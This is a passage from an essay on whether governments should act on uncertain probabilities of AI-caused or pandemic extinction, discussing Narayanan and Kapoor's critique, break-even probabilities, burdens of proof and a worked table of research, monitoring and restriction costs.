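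### Whether governments should use these estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use such probabilities in their decisions at all. They say a forecaster can try to convince a skeptic with past cases, a theory, or personal judgement. Past cases work for car accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think nothing in history resembles extinction caused by AI. Theory helps with asteroids, because scientists can work out how often large impacts occur from thousands of observed small ones, and can calculate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. There is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and they call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

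A good forecasting record is also weak evidence that someone estimates very small risks accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other never goes below 1 percent, so the second overstates a one in a million risk by a factor of 10,000. Their scores would be so similar that telling them apart reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Understating a risk can also go unnoticed during years when the event doesn't happen, as described earlier.

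Their argument also rests on the political premise that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A rule against releasing AI models openly, for example, would hurt the people and companies that benefit from open models, and the government would owe them an explanation. A probability with no method behind it doesn't provide that explanation. Officials may also not know how to interpret the probability. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI disaster at only 15 percent.

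Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prefer policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They don't object to forecasts of existential risk in academic work or private decisions.

The trouble is that refusing to estimate a risk still leaves a decision to make. A government that leaves a technology alone is acting as if the risk were low enough to accept. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, says that everyone works from some model of what will happen, including Narayanan and Kapoor, who claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. She asks by how much. Governments also have to divide their money between asteroids, climate change and AI, and they can't do that by considering only the risks that come with good data. (Hickman worked for the forecasting site Metaculus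 when she wrote this.)

Writing the numbers down also exposes mistakes that a phrase like "very unlikely" would hide. One of Hickman's own examples accidentally contains such a mistake. She imagines a skeptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of a certain huge cyberattack at 1 percent. If the attack happened, the skeptic would raise the risk to 1 in 1,000. But a 1 percent chance of reaching 1 in 1,000 already contributes 1 in 100,000 to the total risk, which is ten times the skeptic's stated figure.

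A reader named Englander raised a similar objection in a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. He asked how anyone can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary if the forecasts are that unreliable. He was happy to prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if the risk is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a survey median shouldn't be enough to justify a ban. But uncertainty about the number is no argument for the status quo, and a government can often decide without settling on a number. It can calculate the break-even probability, which is the risk at which a measure is just worth its cost:

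break-even probability = cost of the measure ÷ (loss from the catastrophe × share of the risk removed)

Officials then only need to judge whether the risk is above or below that line. If every reasonable estimate is on the same side, the disagreement among forecasters doesn't affect the decision.

### Why belief and action carry different burdens

In the earlier example of the kitchen smoke alarm, the chance of a fire was 9 percent after the alarm went off. Someone who hears it should go and look, even though she shouldn't believe that the kitchen is burning, because looking takes a minute and a fire could destroy the house. She would need a much higher probability before soaking the kitchen with a hose, because the water would do a lot of damage if there were no fire.

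So Thorstad can be right that Ord hasn't supported 1 in 30, and it can still be right to spend money on preventing pandemics.

The burden of argument also depends on who stands to lose from the decision. A philanthropist who pays for research with her own money hardly needs to persuade anyone. A government that closes a laboratory or bans a product needs reasons it can give to the people who lose by it. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that the burden is asymmetric, and that people who call for restrictions must defend their probabilities against the charge that they are too high. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor do not give the same scrutiny to the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk.

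That is too one-sided, because people who take risks can harm others too. If a laboratory plans to make an influenza virus more contagious, its neighbours can reasonably ask why it thinks an escape is unlikely, and "nobody has proved otherwise" is a poor answer. A fairer rule would place the burden of argument on anyone who imposes a loss or a danger on people who haven't agreed to it, which in a dispute about dangerous research will often mean both sides.

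### How strong a case each response needs

In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, Chappell argues that a 1 percent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive calls for urgent investigation and precautions. Even he asks for fairly little at those odds, and he leaves open what form the precautions should take.

One commenter objected that AI risk already gets plenty of attention, and that researchers can't usefully study a technology that doesn't exist yet. The second point would be decisive if true, because even a large risk is no reason to fund work that can't reduce it. That point is weaker against pandemic prevention, since clean indoor air and good masks work against pathogens that nobody has made yet.

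The table applies the break-even formula to three kinds of response, using invented costs and effects. It values each death prevented at $1 million, well below the figure US regulators use, so the total loss is $8.2 quadrillion.

| Response | Cost | Share of risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | $100 million | 0.1% | 1 in 82,000 |
| Monitoring | $10 billion | 2% | 1 in 16,400 |
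| Costly restrictions | $10 trillion | 10% | 1 in 82 |

Someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of 1 in 10,000 should already support the research and the monitoring, without further argument from Ord. She would need new evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 120 before supporting the restrictions. If she started from the biorisk experts' 1 percent, a ratio of 1.2 would be enough to justify the restrictions. If she started from one in a million, she would need a ratio of 12 to support even the research and about 12,000 to support the restrictions. The weakest part of any such calculation is usually the estimate of how much of the risk a measure would remove, and a proponent should have to defend that estimate as carefully as the estimate of the risk itself.

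Research needs a weaker case than any other response because it costs little and people can stop it if it leads nowhere. It only has to address a question whose answer could change what people do, such as whether the survivors of a collapse could rebuild. Research that creates dangerous pathogens or publishes how to make them needs a much stronger case, even if its budget is small, because an escape or a publication may be impossible to undo.

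Monitoring includes testing sewage for unfamiliar pathogens and checking who orders synthetic DNA. It costs more, is ongoing, and can intrude on people's privacy, so it needs a somewhat stronger case. But it also produces evidence, and a government that says in advance which findings would lead it to expand or end the programme will be better able to judge the next proposal.

Some measures, such as vaccine factories, stocks of protective equipment and safer laboratories, are worth having almost regardless of Ord's argument, so a critic who thinks his number is far too high can still support them. The superforecasters were the group most doubtful about extinction, but they put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent for natural pathogens and 0.8 percent for engineered ones. Adding these figures, which is only roughly right, gives about 15 million expected deaths, which is a strong reason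 to prepare for pandemics.

Severe restrictions, such as banning a whole line of research, need the strongest case. They take something valuable from people who may dispute the risk, and they can last long after the reasons for them have gone. Thorstad's demand for detailed and strong arguments is reasonable for these measures. A weaker case can justify a temporary rule that expires unless new evidence supports it. But doing nothing can also be irreversible, because a government can lift a ban on publishing a pathogen's genome but can't withdraw the genome once it is public.

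### When an unpopular plan is worth trying

Someone who disagrees with the experts also has to decide whether to act on her own view. She is less likely to be right than if they agreed with her, but being right may be worth more because few other people are trying the same thing.

Suppose she thinks a new plan has a 90 percent chance of working and would then earn $1,000. Experts give it a 10 percent chance and say it would earn only $100. She trusts their judgement as much as her own. If she averages the two probabilities and the two payoffs separately, she gets a 50 percent chance of $550, which is worth $275. If she instead averages what the plan is worth on each view, $900 on hers and $10 on theirs, she gets $455.

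The first calculation is wrong because it treats the chance of success and the size of the payoff as unrelated. If the plan works, she was probably right about it, so the payoff is probably the larger one. Given success, the odds are 9 to 1 that her view was correct, and the expected payoff is

0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910

A 50 percent chance of $910 is worth $455. She can therefore defer to the experts about the probability, as long as she takes into account what success would imply about the payoff.

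This strengthens the earlier case for research that most experts expect to fail. If the experts are wrong to dismiss a danger, the researcher may be one of very few people working on it, and her early results could matter a lot.

The same reasoning doesn't justify defying a consensus when failure does serious harm. If the plan lost $1,000 whenever it failed, it would be worth $800 on her view and minus $890 on the experts' view, which averages to minus $45. A pilot who invents a landing technique that nearly every other pilot rejects is in a much worse position, because the technique might save a few minutes if it works but could kill everyone on board if it fails.
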